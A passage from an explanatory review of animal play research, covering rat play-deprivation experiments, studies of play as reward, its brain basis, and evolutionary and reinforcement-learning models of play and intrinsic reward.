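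Female mating behaviour did not change in either experiment. The team tested females injected with hormones. In the longer experiment, it also tested females in their natural cycle, in case the injections had hidden a deficit.

The results for sociability are harder to interpret. Barrier males from the shorter experiment spent a much larger share of their time near an unfamiliar rat than control males did. But isolated males did not, and neither did barrier males from the longer experiment. If missing play makes males seek company, missing more of it shouldn't cancel the effect. Marquardt and colleagues suggest that losing play early and losing it late might have opposite effects on sociability, which would need a separate experiment to test.

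To measure aggression, the team put a smaller male into each resident's home cage, with ten residents per group. Isolated males made clearly more aggressive moves than controls. Barrier males fell in between, and their difference from controls narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the barrier group is the better test of play, this result weakens the case that the lack of play itself caused the aggression. The team ran this test only on males, so we don't know whether deprived females would also have been more aggressive.

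Anxiety-like behaviour, memory for objects and recognition of a familiar rat did not change in either sex. General harm from poor housing would probably have affected some of these too, so it is a less likely explanation for the mating results.

Deprivation did affect both sexes in an experiment on helping, which tested only four or five rats per group. A rat could free its cage-mate from a box into which cold water was dripping. Barrier rats took longer than controls over the first six days but caught up over the next six. They were still living behind the barrier, so the delay was an effect of current deprivation and apparently temporary.

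*Juvenile male rats form preferences based on strain when playing in groups* notes that the sex difference in play shrinks when each rat grows up with a single partner of its own sex, which is how Marquardt and colleagues housed their controls. This makes it less likely that the effects appeared in males because they normally play more and so missed more play. Males may depend more on play for their social development, as the team believes, or the tests may have missed effects in females.

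Achterberg and colleagues found less of an effect from play deprivation. They tested whether it would worsen the effects of a missing gene, neurexin1α, which helps nerve cells communicate and which other researchers have linked to autism and schizophrenia. To prevent play, they kept half of their rats, with and without the gene, behind a perforated divider from day 21 to day 42. At 11 weeks, they introduced unfamiliar rats to each other in 43 pairs. The deprived rats wrestled, boxed and kicked about as much as the others. They spent more time sniffing and grooming their partners in general, but less time investigating the anogenital area.

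In a separate test of 49 adults, the deprived rats spent slightly less of their time near a stranger, whereas the barrier males in the shorter experiment by Marquardt and colleagues had spent more. Play therefore does not seem to reliably build sociability. Achterberg and colleagues call the consequences of deprivation "modest", and the lack of play did not worsen the effects of the missing gene.

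They also suggest that the effects were small because their rats met in fairly safe conditions. In earlier experiments, play-deprived rats had trouble when they faced an aggressive opponent and had to use the right signals to manage the conflict. Perhaps the deficit appears mainly when an encounter goes badly.

### Training for the unexpected

That is roughly what we would expect from "training for the unexpected", the version of the practice hypothesis that Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001) proposed in *Mammalian play*. They suggested that play teaches an animal to recover from losing control. A playing animal switches rapidly between movements like those of serious behaviour and movements that throw it off balance or put it at a disadvantage. Each time, it has to regain its footing or its composure. If it later slips while fleeing a predator, it should then have more ways of recovering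 and be less likely to panic.

If play were simple rehearsal, the best play would copy the serious act as closely as possible, and self-handicapping would waste practice. A lamb preparing to flee from wolves would have little reason to twist in mid-air and land awkwardly. But if play is training for the unexpected, the awkwardness itself is useful practice. Špinka and colleagues also expect new or unpredictable things to prompt play.

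The two ideas also lead to different predictions about adults. If play is rehearsal, it should improve the acts the animal rehearsed, such as fighting or hunting. If play is training for the unexpected, it should help most when something goes wrong, even in situations quite unlike the original game.

The reversal experiments partly fit the second prediction. Wrestling involves no levers or food rewards, so rehearsal does not obviously explain why a rat deprived of it would respond differently when rewards switch. But a reward that moves is very different from a fall or a sudden shock, and the deprived rats did not clearly cope worse.

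A more direct test would vary the risk in play while keeping the animals' company the same. *Opportunities for risk-taking during play alters cognitive performance and prefrontal inhibitory signalling* (Bijlsma, Birza and colleagues, 2024) reports both effects in male and female rats. This supports the idea that risk is one of the features of play that produce its effects. It also suggests that play affects females more than the barrier experiments imply.

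Marquardt and colleagues' results offer little support for the emotional half of the hypothesis. Their deprived rats were no more anxious than controls in an open arena or on a raised maze, although both places were unfamiliar and exposed. These results are not decisive, because the tests measure unease more than recovery from a shock. None of the deprivation experiments described here tested the physical half, for example by measuring how well a deprived rat regains its balance.

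Marquardt and colleagues argue that their aggression result counts against the practice theory, because rats that had missed the practice fought more. This argument is weak because practice should make an animal fight better, not necessarily more often, and the team did not measure how skilfully the males fought. Sergio Pellis told Knowable Magazine that rats without playmates grow up worse at fighting and at sex, as the practice theory predicts.

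The mating results are also ambiguous. Males that never wrestled may mount less often because they didn't practice the nape contact that comes before mating, because they are slower to read a partner's signals, or because they are less interested in sex.

### Kittens with and without toys

Cats provide a cleaner test of whether play builds a particular skill. Caro studied how domestic kittens become hunters in a doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews, and later published a paper on part of the subject, *Effects of the mother, object play, and adult experience on predation* (1980). Kittens that grew up without toys to play with caught prey as well as those that had them.

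Caro's other findings show that experience improves hunting. Cats that had encountered prey as kittens caught it better as adults, and the mother's presence at those encounters helped, as did hunting experience in adulthood. The null result therefore does not mean that hunting is instinctive and needs no practice. The tests were sensitive enough to detect the effect of experience, but toys did not provide the right kind.

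The training also made cats specialists in the prey they had met as kittens, with little improvement on other kinds. If practice on one kind of prey barely carries over to another, we shouldn't expect playing with a ball of wool to help a kitten much with catching mice.

Caro's experiment counts against the popular idea that object play is hunting practice. It doesn't show that play in general is useless for hunting, because kittens without toys can still stalk their littermates. Knowable Magazine describes a similar result from 2020 in captive Asian small-clawed otters, which juggle stones. The keenest jugglers were no better than other otters at getting food out of a stuffed tennis ball or a screw-top container. The otter study only compared animals that already differed in how much they juggled, whereas Caro's experiment kept toys from some kittens.

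### How little play may be enough

Pellis suspects that a small amount of play is enough. According to Knowable Magazine, studies of rats, ground squirrels and other rodents suggest that an animal needs only a little play to develop a prefrontal cortex like that of its more playful peers.

The deprivation experiments and the null results in meerkats could both hold if a lack of play harms only animals that have hardly played at all. All the meerkats had played, and animals that have hardly played may be very rare outside a laboratory.

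The daily hour of play only partly supports this idea. It brought the rats' choices closer to normal but left the inhibitory signals in their prefrontal cortex weak. An hour also may not be a small amount of play. Marquardt and colleagues found that deprived juveniles play more than usual when they get the chance, so a rat might fit much of a normal day's play into that hour.

If Pellis is right, most play needs another explanation, because young rats keep wrestling for weeks after they have played enough for their development, and wrestling uses energy. Natural selection may have favoured playing more than necessary, since a pup can't know when its playmates will disappear. Or the urge to play may have no mechanism that switches it off once development no longer requires it.

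### Flexibility and restraint, or particular skills

The rat experiments suggest that play develops general social abilities more than particular skills. Play fighting continues only if both rats hold back and respond to each other, and rats that missed it, or did it badly, seem to have trouble doing this. Some are quicker to turn aggressive, and some mishandle a dangerous opponent. The evidence that play develops restraint is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it develops flexibility, which comes mainly from a task in which the supposedly rigid rats earned more reversals. But the increase in aggression was clear only in males that had been kept completely alone.

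The strongest conclusion from these experiments is that play with peers affects how the prefrontal cortex develops in rats, and that its absence changes how males mate. The evidence comes from experiments with random or balanced groups, which limited play in several ways, each with different side effects. The conclusion applies only to wrestling, in a species that wrestles a great deal. Caro's study of kittens shows that it tells us little about object play, and the macaque study is still the best evidence on leaping and climbing.

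## Experiments on whether animals want play for its own sake

Depriving young rats of play changes how they develop, but it reveals little about what they want from play. An animal that plays repeatedly probably finds play rewarding, but *Nuancing ‘Emotional’ Social Play*, a review of play and emotion, treats repetition as only indirect evidence. Experimenters learn more by making an animal choose between play and something else, or work for play that brings no further reward.

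### Choosing play and working for it

*The neurobiology of social play and its rewarding value in rats* (Vanderschuren, Achterberg and Trezza, 2016) separates three parts of a reward: the pleasure of having it, the willingness to approach or work for it, and learning where and how to get it.

The usual test of pleasure uses two linked chambers that look, feel or smell different. Over several sessions, a young rat plays with a partner in one chamber and spends the same amount of time in the other, either alone or with a partner drugged to make it unplayful. The experimenters then let the rat move freely between them. If it spends more time where it used to play, it presumably associates that chamber with something good.

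Calcagnetti and Schechter first tried this with play in 1992. Each rat had a partner in both chambers, but one of the partners had been given scopolamine, which made it unplayful. The rats preferred the chamber where they had met the playful partner. Company alone can't explain this preference, though the rats might have disliked the drugged partner for reasons other than its lack of play.

Vanderschuren and colleagues also compared ten rats with one another. Rats that pinned and pounced more during the training sessions later showed a stronger preference for the play chamber (correlations of 0.66 and 0.73), while the amount of sniffing did not significantly predict the preference. Being pinned predicted it about as well as pinning did, which counts against the idea that the reward lies in winning. However, the effects of pinning and being pinned are hard to separate with only ten rats and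 partners that keep swapping roles.

Company without play is also rewarding, but less so. In one study, rats came to prefer a chamber after two sessions there with a playful partner, but needed eight sessions when the partner was behind a barrier. When they could see and smell a partner but not touch it, they came to avoid the chamber.

Rats will learn to press a lever for a short bout of play. To measure how much a rat wants play, experimenters require more presses for each bout until the rat gives up. In the early 1960s, young chimpanzees also pressed a lever for the chance to interact with an experimenter, and they preferred play to petting. Hunger or tastier food made them more interested in eating, but even then they chose play about half the time.

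Nobody gave these animals food or a mate for playing, and Vanderschuren and colleagues conclude that animals play because they enjoy it.

### Rats that seek out tickling

An experimenter can stand in for a rat's playmate by rolling the rat onto its back and tickling its belly, which resembles the contact in a play fight. Rats respond with calls at about 50 kHz, too high for people to hear, which they also make during other rewarding activities. *Rat tickling*, a systematic review of 56 experiments, reports that tickling generally makes rats call more and approach people more readily, although individual rats vary.

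In *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats* (2025), Hayashi, Tateishi and colleagues tickled adolescent rats for ten days, but only when a rat stood up with both front paws against the wall. On the first day, the rats avoided the hand, rarely stood and hardly called. By the tenth day, they stood up more often and called far more. The rats then had further sessions in which they were tickled in one chamber but not in another. Afterwards, they spent more time in the tickling chamber than they had before, and stood up there more often.

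The rats seem to have learned to stand against a wall to get tickled, since standing there is not part of a play fight. When the team blocked receptors for the hormone oxytocin in part of the hypothalamus, the rats lost their preference for the tickling chamber, stood up less, and accepted tickling less often when they did stand. A rat that stands up and then refuses tickling may be acting partly from habit, so a learned request does not always mean the animal wants play at that moment.

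Tickling is an imperfect substitute for play. *Play fighting revisited* (2024), a review from the University of Lethbridge, disputes that rats regard the two as equivalent. In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, rats with less play experience responded to tickling as positively as controls. The paper's explanation is that being tickled is passive and may take little practice, whereas playing with another rat requires assessing and responding to it. Rats' positive responses to tickling are therefore good evidence that they enjoy this kind of touch, but weaker evidence about what motivates them to wrestle.

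### Play after a period without it

Experimenters can make young rats play more by keeping them alone first. Panksepp, Siviy and Normansell recommend this method in *The psychobiology of play* for controlling play tightly. Achterberg and Vanderschuren (2023) write in *The neurobiology of social play behaviour* that a few hours alone are enough. About three and a half hours produce half of the maximum increase. Rats kept alone for 24 hours also press a lever more for a chance to play than rats kept alone for two hours.

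Like hunger, the appetite for play grows the longer an animal goes without it and shrinks once the animal has had enough. In one experiment, rats that lived in groups, and so could play whenever they liked, did not come to prefer the play chamber. In another, group-housed adolescents did form a preference, but only when their partners also lived in groups. Part of the increase in play after isolation may be an appetite for company, because a rat kept alone is deprived of that too.

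A few hours alone can hardly damage a rat's ability to wrestle or get along with others. If it played only to maintain those abilities, it would have little reason to play so much more after being alone.

Rats also don't need to learn what play is good for before they do it. In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp housed some pups alone from 15 days of age, when play has barely begun, and left others with their mother and littermates or with littermates only. From day 24 every pup lived alone. When the experimenters paired pups raised the same way, those isolated from day 15 played as often as the rest, though they had had very little opportunity to learn that play led to anything else.

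### Touch or contest

Touching the partner's nape is clearly part of the reward for rats, because numbing either the snout or the nape suppresses play. The partner's response also seems to matter. Rats keep pouncing on a partner that a drug has made unresponsive, but *Play fighting revisited* reports that they lose interest over repeated meetings and find a completely unresponsive partner unpleasant.

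Warthogs play by trying to strike each other on the face and shoulders. A sitting warthog leaves a shoulder exposed, but in more than 80% of cases the attacker ignored the shoulder. It pushed at the sitting animal's head until that animal got up and wrestled, and only then went for the shoulder. The contest seems to make reaching the target more rewarding.

Some social play doesn't depend on a partner's resistance. When a third Asian small-clawed otter joins a wrestling pair, it bites the hind legs of the otter that is already on its back and can't defend them. *Play fighting revisited* concludes that mouthing a partner and competing for a target are separate kinds of play with separate rewards.

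The warthogs preferred a partner that pushes back, so animals may value having an effect on the world, not just the sensations of play. Psychologists have used puzzles, levers and switches to look for this motive outside play.

### Puzzles without prizes

Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported the best-known of these experiments in 1950. They fixed a mechanical puzzle in the cages of rhesus monkeys. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hasp. The puzzle was empty, and the monkeys got no reward for opening it. The monkeys worked at it anyway, and over about two weeks became quick and accurate. When the experimenters then put food in the puzzle, the monkeys did worse.

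The three psychologists proposed a "manipulation drive". At the time, most of their colleagues traced behaviour to a few bodily needs, such as hunger and thirst, and to whatever an animal had learned to associate with satisfying them. That theory didn't explain why a monkey would work on a puzzle if it had never found food in one. But naming a new drive after each puzzling behaviour explains very little, since the only evidence for a manipulation drive is the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

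Robert White, a psychologist at Harvard, offered a broader account in 1959. He defined competence as an animal's capacity to deal effectively with its surroundings. Mammals acquire most of that capacity slowly, and White argued that a motive he called effectance makes them practise. Effectance is active when an animal has no urgent needs, and it is satisfied when the animal has an effect on its surroundings. A baby that shakes a rattle gets a small feeling of efficacy each time the rattle makes a noise.

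White noted that monkeys returned to an unrewarded hasp and opened it seven or eight times over several days. A monkey that only wanted to know what was behind it could have stopped after the first time. But White thought the motive subsides once a situation has no new possibilities to explore. An animal with this motive wants to produce effects and gains competence as a result. It doesn't have to want the competence, or mind losing an ability it has finished exploring.

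Boredom could be a simpler explanation for the monkeys' persistence. A caged monkey has little else to do, and a hasp it can move is more interesting than a wall. To rule this out, experimenters would have to offer the puzzle to monkeys with plenty of other things to do.

### Earned food, choices and switches

Many animals will work for food even when the same food is free. Glen Jensen described this in 1963, after giving 200 rats a choice between pellets in a dish and pellets they had to earn by pressing a bar. Many of the rats earned much of their meal. Later researchers found the same tendency in pigeons, starlings and several other species, and called it contrafreeloading.

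Jensen's own results suggest that much of the rats' pressing was habit, though it looks like a taste for being in control. The rats had earned between 40 and 1,280 pellets by pressing before the test, and those with more practice were keener to go on pressing.

Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus argued in a 1997 review that the animals are gathering information. By working a second source of food, an animal learns whether that source still provides any, which will matter if the free supply runs out. This explains why hungry animals do it less, since they can't spare the time to check. But hunger also overrides White's motive, so the finding fits both explanations. Not all animals show the tendency. Mikel Delgado and colleagues found in 2021 that pet cats mostly ate from the tray and left the food puzzle alone.

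Experiments on choice remove some of these complications. In one that Catania and Sagvolden published in 1980, pigeons could peck to reach either a stage where several keys might earn food or a stage where only one could. Food came at the same rate in both stages, but the pigeons moderately preferred the one with several keys. This may be a preference for choice itself, or it may be an inherited rule of thumb. A wild bird with several places to feed is safer than a bird with one, so natural selection could favour the preference without giving the bird any interest in control.

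In the 1960s, Lee Kavanau gave captive white-footed mice switches that controlled the lights and a motor-driven running wheel. The mice readily ran in the wheel when they had started it themselves, but promptly stopped it when the experimenter started it. They also tended to reverse changes that the experimenter made to the lighting. The wheel was the same in both cases, so the mice seem to have cared who started it. They may just as well have disliked any sudden disturbance they did not cause, since in the wild it could be a predator such as an owl.

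### Play without a cortex

If a rat played because it had worked out the future benefits, we would expect play to depend on the cortex, which supports much of a mammal's flexible planning. Panksepp (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, reports that rats still played as juveniles after surgeons removed their whole cortex as newborns. Pairs of these rats pinned each other about half as often as normal pairs, and for shorter periods, but played about as vigorously. When one of them played with an intact rat, the two did not differ in how often they pinned each other. The rats without a cortex also invited play as often as other rats, so Panksepp judged that their motivation to play was essentially intact and attributed the drop in pinning to clumsier movement and duller touch.

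Rats without a cortex also take turns at having the advantage in play fights as often as intact rats do. But their defences are simpler and don't change as they grow up, and they treat all partners alike, according to *The role of the medial prefrontal cortex in the play fighting*. By contrast, an intact subordinate adult male usually stays on its feet when it plays with a female or another subordinate, and rolls onto its back for a dominant male, according to Pellis, Pellis and Bell (2010), in *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain*. So the urge to play comes from deeper in the brain, and the cortex adjusts play to the partner.

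One of the deeper regions is the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain area that also helps to control calls, attack and escape. In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) used a drug to shut this region down in four rats. The rats called less when tickled and were less willing to chase the experimenter's hand, a game that rats take up quickly. The team then recorded from 82 single nerve cells, of which 41 became more active during the chase and 10 became less active. The cells that responded strongly to both chasing and tickling lay mostly along the sides of the region, and switching off those parts disrupted both the chasing and the responses to tickling.

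Chasing a hand and lying on one's back under it involve very different movements and sensations, so cells that respond to both are more likely to reflect playfulness than any particular movement. A second drug also reduced play, but it had wider effects on how the rats moved, which may partly explain why those rats played less.

Play also depends on brain chemicals involved in other rewards. Morphine makes young rats play more. Naloxone, which blocks the effects of the brain's own opioids, makes them play less, press a lever less for play, and not develop a preference for the play chamber. Dopamine affects how hard they will work for a playmate. *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior* (Lee, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the brain's control of play to a connection between two reward areas, which works differently in males and females.

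Together these results favour an inbuilt drive over a calculation of future benefit. They don't establish that the drive has its own brain circuit. Most of the brain areas involved also serve other social behaviour, and *Play fighting revisited* leaves open whether a distinct play circuit exists. Biologists also disagree about whether one drive motivates all play or each kind of play has its own.

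### Limits on play

A shortage of food easily weakens the urge to play, as the meerkat feeding experiment showed, and so does fear. The midbrain cells that Gloveli and colleagues found to be most active during play and tickling became less active in conditions that make rats anxious.

Rats also play less after puberty, mainly because they start play less often. A rat that is pounced on still defends itself at least 80% of the time, much as it did when young. Play rises and falls with age in the same way in rats without a cortex, so it is unlikely that a rat plays less because it has judged itself competent. The decline appears to be part of how the drive develops.

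Players hold back during a bout. Pellis and colleagues describe how an observer can tell when rats' play has turned into a real fight, because the rats stop going for the nape and bite the flanks and rump instead. Many species also signal that they are playing. Dogs bow, monkeys and apes make particular faces, and rats move with a bouncy gait. Rats' 50 kHz calls may also be a signal, though researchers are less sure of this than they used to be.

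Rats also handicap themselves in play. In a serious fight, a rat that has its opponent on its back keeps its own hind feet on the ground for balance. In play, juveniles in particular often climb on top with all four feet, which makes them less stable. *Play fighting revisited* reports that a counterattack from below succeeds about 30% of the time against a rat with its hind feet on the ground, and more than 70% of the time against one that has climbed on. The rat underneath has usually handicapped itself too, because rolling over is a poorer defence than staying upright.

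Other animals restrain themselves at different points in a play fight. Degus, which are South American rodents, kick each other at full force but rarely keep attacking a partner that has fallen over. Young Visayan warty pigs keep attacking until the loser runs away or submits, and in about 30% of cases the loser then attacks the winner.

A rat that wanted control over its partner would keep its hind feet on the floor. Pellis and colleagues suggest that juveniles are drawn to losing control, as we would expect if play trains animals for the unexpected. A simpler possibility is that the rat wants the game to continue. Play tends to stop when one partner dominates completely, and a rat that sometimes gives up its advantage will still have a partner later. On both accounts, the rat gives up some control during the bout, even if it ends up more capable.

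### The activity or the ability

A young rat could want the wrestling itself, the experience of getting better at it, or the lasting ability to do it. The chamber tests, the rebound in play after a few hours alone, and the play of rats without a cortex are all consistent with wanting the wrestling itself. None of these findings requires the rat to have any attitude towards its own abilities.

The desire for a challenge is harder to classify. A warthog that makes its partner stand up might want to improve, or it might just like shoving. An experimenter could test this by offering it two partners that resist equally hard, one whose style it has already mastered and one against whom it is still improving. If it wants to improve, it should choose the second partner and move on when its progress stops, whereas if it just likes shoving, it should have no steady preference.

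A desire for the ability itself would need a different test. We would have to give an animal an ability it doesn't currently use, such as opening a second door with a lever, and see whether it would give something up to keep the lever. The pigeon and mouse experiments come closest, but the pigeons' extra keys were about to be useful, and the mice were reacting to a change that had already happened. Neither experiment required an animal to give up something now to keep an ability for later.

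Natural selection may never have needed to produce such a motive, since a rat that simply enjoys wrestling will develop whatever abilities wrestling builds.

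## Mathematical models of how play and intrinsic rewards evolve

An inherited taste for wrestling can spread among rats only if the rats that have it leave more offspring than the rest. Biologists can't rerun evolution to see when that happens, so they build mathematical models. They assume how much each behaviour helps or harms an animal's survival and reproduction, then work out which behaviour natural selection would favour. Such a model can show that an explanation is possible and what conditions it needs, but not whether a real species meets them.

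### Foraging, playing or resting

According to the practice hypothesis, young animals play to get better at adult life. But they could often learn faster by doing the adult activity itself, which might also feed them. Mallpress and Špinka asked whether an animal could still do best by playing when play uses more energy than foraging and teaches it less.

The model's imaginary mammal has 200 periods between first moving about on its own and reaching sexual maturity. In each period it spends its spare time foraging, playing or resting. Its state consists of its energy reserve, which can reach 300 units, and its ability, which ranges from 0 to 100 points. It starves if its energy reserve falls to zero.

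Foraging uses 2 units of energy and brings in 5 with probability 0.7. Play uses 3 and brings in nothing, and rest uses 1. For the first 50 periods, a parent also supplies 3 units with probability 0.7. The animal is most likely to be killed by a predator while foraging and least likely while resting. To reproduce, it must reach period 200 with at least 150 units of energy. In one version of the model, its chance of reproducing then rises with its ability, from 0.1 to 0.9.

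The best activity now depends on what the animal will do later, so the calculation runs backwards from maturity, a method called stochastic dynamic programming. At period 200 every combination of energy and ability has a known value, which is the chance of reproducing, or zero if the animal has too little energy. For period 199, the calculation works out where each activity could lead from each combination, weights the results by their probabilities, and picks the best activity. Those values then serve for period 198, and so on back to the start. After weaning, the value of playing is

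U_play(x, a, t) = (1 − m) × [s × U\*(x − 3, a + 1, t + 1) + (1 − s) × U\*(x − 3, a, t + 1)]

where x is energy, a is ability and t is the period. The chance of dying while playing is m, and the chance of gaining a point of ability is s. U\* is the value of the next state if the animal chooses well from then on.

### A worked example

With the default settings, the risk of death is 0.002 per period of foraging and 0.0002 per period of play. Foraging adds a point of ability with probability 0.8, and play with probability 0.5. Suppose for the moment that energy doesn't matter, that animals gain ability at the average rate, and that the chance of reproducing rises in a straight line with ability. An animal that survives with ability a then reproduces with probability 0.1 + 0.008a.

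If the animal has only 50 periods, foraging is better. A forager gains 40 points and survives with probability 0.905. If it survives, it has a 0.42 chance of reproducing, so its overall chance is 0.38. A player gains 25 points and survives with probability 0.990, for an overall chance of 0.30.

Over 200 periods, play is better. The player reaches 100 points and survives with probability 0.961, so its overall chance is 0.86. The forager reaches 100 points after 125 periods, but if it keeps foraging to the end, it survives with probability 0.67 and its overall chance is 0.60. Even if it stopped at 100 points and rested, its overall chance would be only about 0.70.

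An animal learns faster by foraging than by playing, but play carries a lower risk of death per point of ability gained, averaging 0.0004 compared with 0.0025 for foraging. An animal with little time should therefore learn by foraging despite the danger, while one with plenty of time can learn more slowly and safely through play.

Accounting for energy changes this result, because an animal that only played would starve. Starting with 100 units of energy, it would lose about 0.9 per period while its parent fed it and 3 per period after that, and would run out around period 68. In the full model, animals start by foraging and begin to play at about period 25, once they have built up reserves. They play more and forage less until about period 150, when most have reached full ability, and then they rest.

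Based on the same averages, an animal that foraged for 96 periods, played for 47 and rested for 57 would reach full ability with just over 150 units of energy. Its overall chance of reproducing would be about 0.73, only slightly better than the 0.70 for foraging and resting without play.

This small advantage is easily lost. By default, energy reserves above 150 units give the animal no extra benefit. When Mallpress and Špinka let additional reserves increase the animal's reproductive success, play became very rare in this version of the model.

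### When the model predicts play

Mallpress and Špinka built four versions of their model. Greater ability makes foraging safer in one version and more productive in another, and in the other two it improves the chance of reproducing. Animals learn only from play in one of those two, but also learn from foraging in the other, which is used in the worked example. For each setting, the table gives the values at which animals spend at least 5% of their free choices on play when the other settings keep their defaults.

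| Setting and default | Escaping predators | Catching prey | Reproducing, only play teaches | Reproducing, foraging also teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cost of play (3) | up to 5 | up to 3 | all tested values (1–14) | up to 12 |
| Chance that play adds a point (0.5) | 0.3 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.01 or more | 0.05 or more |
| Death risk per period of foraging (0.002) | 0.0012 or more, for a beginner | 0.0017 or more | up to 0.06 | 0.0003–0.015 |
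| Periods of parental feeding (50) | up to 80 | 10–50 | all tested values (1–100) | all tested values (1–100) |
| Ability at the start (0) | up to 85 | 0 only | up to 90 | up to 40 |

In the version of the model with predators, a beginner's risk while foraging is 0.005 by default and falls as the animal's ability grows. Play fills all the animal's spare time until weaning, then drops steeply. Even at the bottom of the range, foraging has to be about six times as dangerous for a beginner as play. That may be false for some species. For example, sea lions killed fur seal pups mostly while the pups were playing in tidal pools.

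The hunter version of the model is the most fragile, because several default parameter values lie at the very edge of the range in which play appears. In the model, animals play only if they start out as very poor hunters, catching something on at most 10% of attempts, and only while their parents feed them. Mallpress and Špinka have cats in mind for this version. If practice through play barely benefits a hunter, it is less surprising that Caro's kittens hunted equally well whether or not they had been given toys.

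Play is most robust in the version of the model where animals learn only by playing, which Mallpress and Špinka admit is hardly surprising. They consider this version closest to rats, which learn few social skills from foraging because they forage alone. But in this version play becomes more common as maturity approaches, until about 60% of animals are playing at any one time, whereas play in laboratory rats is already declining by then. The version from the worked example comes closer to the rise and fall in play around weaning seen in several mammals.

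All four versions of the model assume that play builds ability, so they can't be evidence that it does. They also don't specify what play looks like, since any safe activity that teaches something counts as play, even a drill. Mallpress and Špinka can only speculate about why animals leap and tumble instead of repeating one useful movement. Varied practice may prepare an animal better for the unexpected. Play may also train several abilities at once, or lead the animal to actions it would never discover in a drill.

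The calculation predicts when a young animal should play, but not what motivates it to play. A young animal would play at much the same times if it simply liked playing and felt the urge when it was safe and well fed.

### Play that spreads without teaching anything

*To play or not to play?* (Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt, 2015) starts with a model in which play has no direct benefit. The simulated animals breed once and then die. They forage when their energy falls below a threshold and otherwise rest. The food supply shrinks during each generation and is restored for the next. A mutant sometimes plays instead of resting, which uses more energy and makes it more likely to die.

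Play nevertheless spread throughout the population and persisted at a low rate. A player gets hungry sooner, so it forages earlier and leaves less food for the others. Biologists call a behaviour spiteful if it harms the animal that performs it but may harm others even more. Players in this model can outcompete others for food without getting better at finding it.

When Auerbach and Kanarek instead let play improve foraging, it evolved quickly and animals spent more and more time playing, until the players became so good at finding food that they exhausted it. Their population then collapsed and play disappeared. This can't happen in Mallpress and Špinka's model, where an animal's food supply doesn't depend on how much the others eat.

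Sharpe argued that play in meerkats must be adaptive because it has such large disadvantages. These simulations show that an activity with disadvantages can spread even if it teaches an animal nothing. However, they only work when many animals share a limited food supply, and they would work equally well for any other activity that makes an animal hungry.

Smaldino, Palagi and colleagues (2019) reached a stricter conclusion with a different model. Simple play emerges only if it benefits the animal at least as much as other uses of its time and energy would. Complex play can evolve afterwards, depending on how its benefits and drawbacks are spread over the animal's life. This fits the view that play began in a simple form and later gained other uses in some lineages.

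### Play as preparation for cooperating or fighting

Social play raises a further problem, because a skill for dealing with others may be useful only if the others have it too. Durand and Schank (2015) modelled this in *The evolution of social play by learning to cooperate* using the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the other hunter cooperates too.

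In the model, a juvenile with a gene for play learns to cooperate by playing with another juvenile that has the gene. As adults, those that learned to cooperate do so in the stag hunt, and the food they obtain lets them reproduce. Play could evolve when the animals gathered in small groups, presumably because a few players are then likely to meet one another, while in a large mixed population they would mostly meet animals that don't cooperate.

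Animals can cooperate without sharing fairly, since a hunter that gets only a quarter of a stag may still do better than with a hare. *Toward a Theory of the Evolution of Fair Play* (Schank, Burghardt and Pellis, 2018) models play that teaches juveniles to share. Adults that have learned fairness pool their food at each step and divide it equally, while the rest keep what they find.

Pooling food makes each animal's supply steadier without changing its average share. If each animal has a probability of 0.0875 of finding 40 units at each step, it averages 3.5 units per step whether or not it shares. An animal that keeps its own food usually gets nothing and occasionally gets a lot, whereas all the sharers in a group receive the same amount at each step. The steadier supply helps sharers because animals in the model must wait between births, so they turn a sudden glut into offspring less efficiently.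 Fair play evolved despite a risk of dying during play, and fairness was most beneficial when food came in large amounts that were hard to obtain.

Cenni and Fawcett (2018), in *The coevolution of juvenile play-fighting and adult competition*, assumed instead that play fighting makes animals better fighters. Their simulated populations ended up either with juveniles that played for a long time and adults that fought fiercely, or with juveniles that played little and adults that settled disputes without fighting. Societies in which a few animals do most of the breeding tended towards the first outcome.

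Meerkats live in that kind of society, so they should be a good example of play as training for combat. Yet Sharpe found that play did not make them better fighters. The model's logic may be sound, but its assumption about what play teaches does not seem to hold for meerkats.

### Rewards that best serve another aim

In these models, genes or optimal choices determine how much an animal plays. Real animals also learn, and evolution influences them partly through what they find rewarding. Some theories trace reward to the body's need to keep variables such as temperature within safe limits. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that these theories still need evolution to explain where the limits and drives came from.

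In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed the optimal reward framework to formalise that part of the explanation. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives the fuller account. The framework separates what an agent finds rewarding from its fitness, which is its success by the standard of evolution or a designer, such as the number of offspring it has or parcels it delivers.

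Take an agent A with a particular way of learning, a range of environments it might be born into, and a set of possible reward functions. For each reward function r, let the agent live out its life in many of those environments, learning to get as much of r as it can. Call the record of a life h and its fitness F(h). The optimal reward function is

r\* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

over the environments and over chance events within each life. Evolution or the designer searches for a good reward across many lives, while the agent searches for good behaviour within one life.

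The optimal reward can never do worse than rewarding the agent for fitness itself, because fitness is one of the candidate rewards. The optimal reward does better when the agent learns too slowly, or lives too briefly, for fitness to be a useful guide.

Singh and colleagues produced something like play in a simulated agent. They put the agent in a small grid with two boxes, whose positions varied from one life to another. To eat, the agent had to find a closed box, open it and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. Fitness was the amount of food the agent ate in its life. In one condition, the boxes contained food only in the last 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps.

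The team tested 54,000 reward functions. In this condition, the best one gave the agent 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on the boxes, and −0.05 at most moments when it was hungry. The penalty fell to −0.01 when a box was half open, which happens just after the agent opens it. Opening boxes therefore slightly reduced the agent's penalty even while they were empty. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes, so when food appeared it had already learned how to reach and open them. It ate more over its life than an agent with the best reward based on food alone.

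The optimal reward had to balance play against food, because too much interest in the boxes was harmful. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents ate less.

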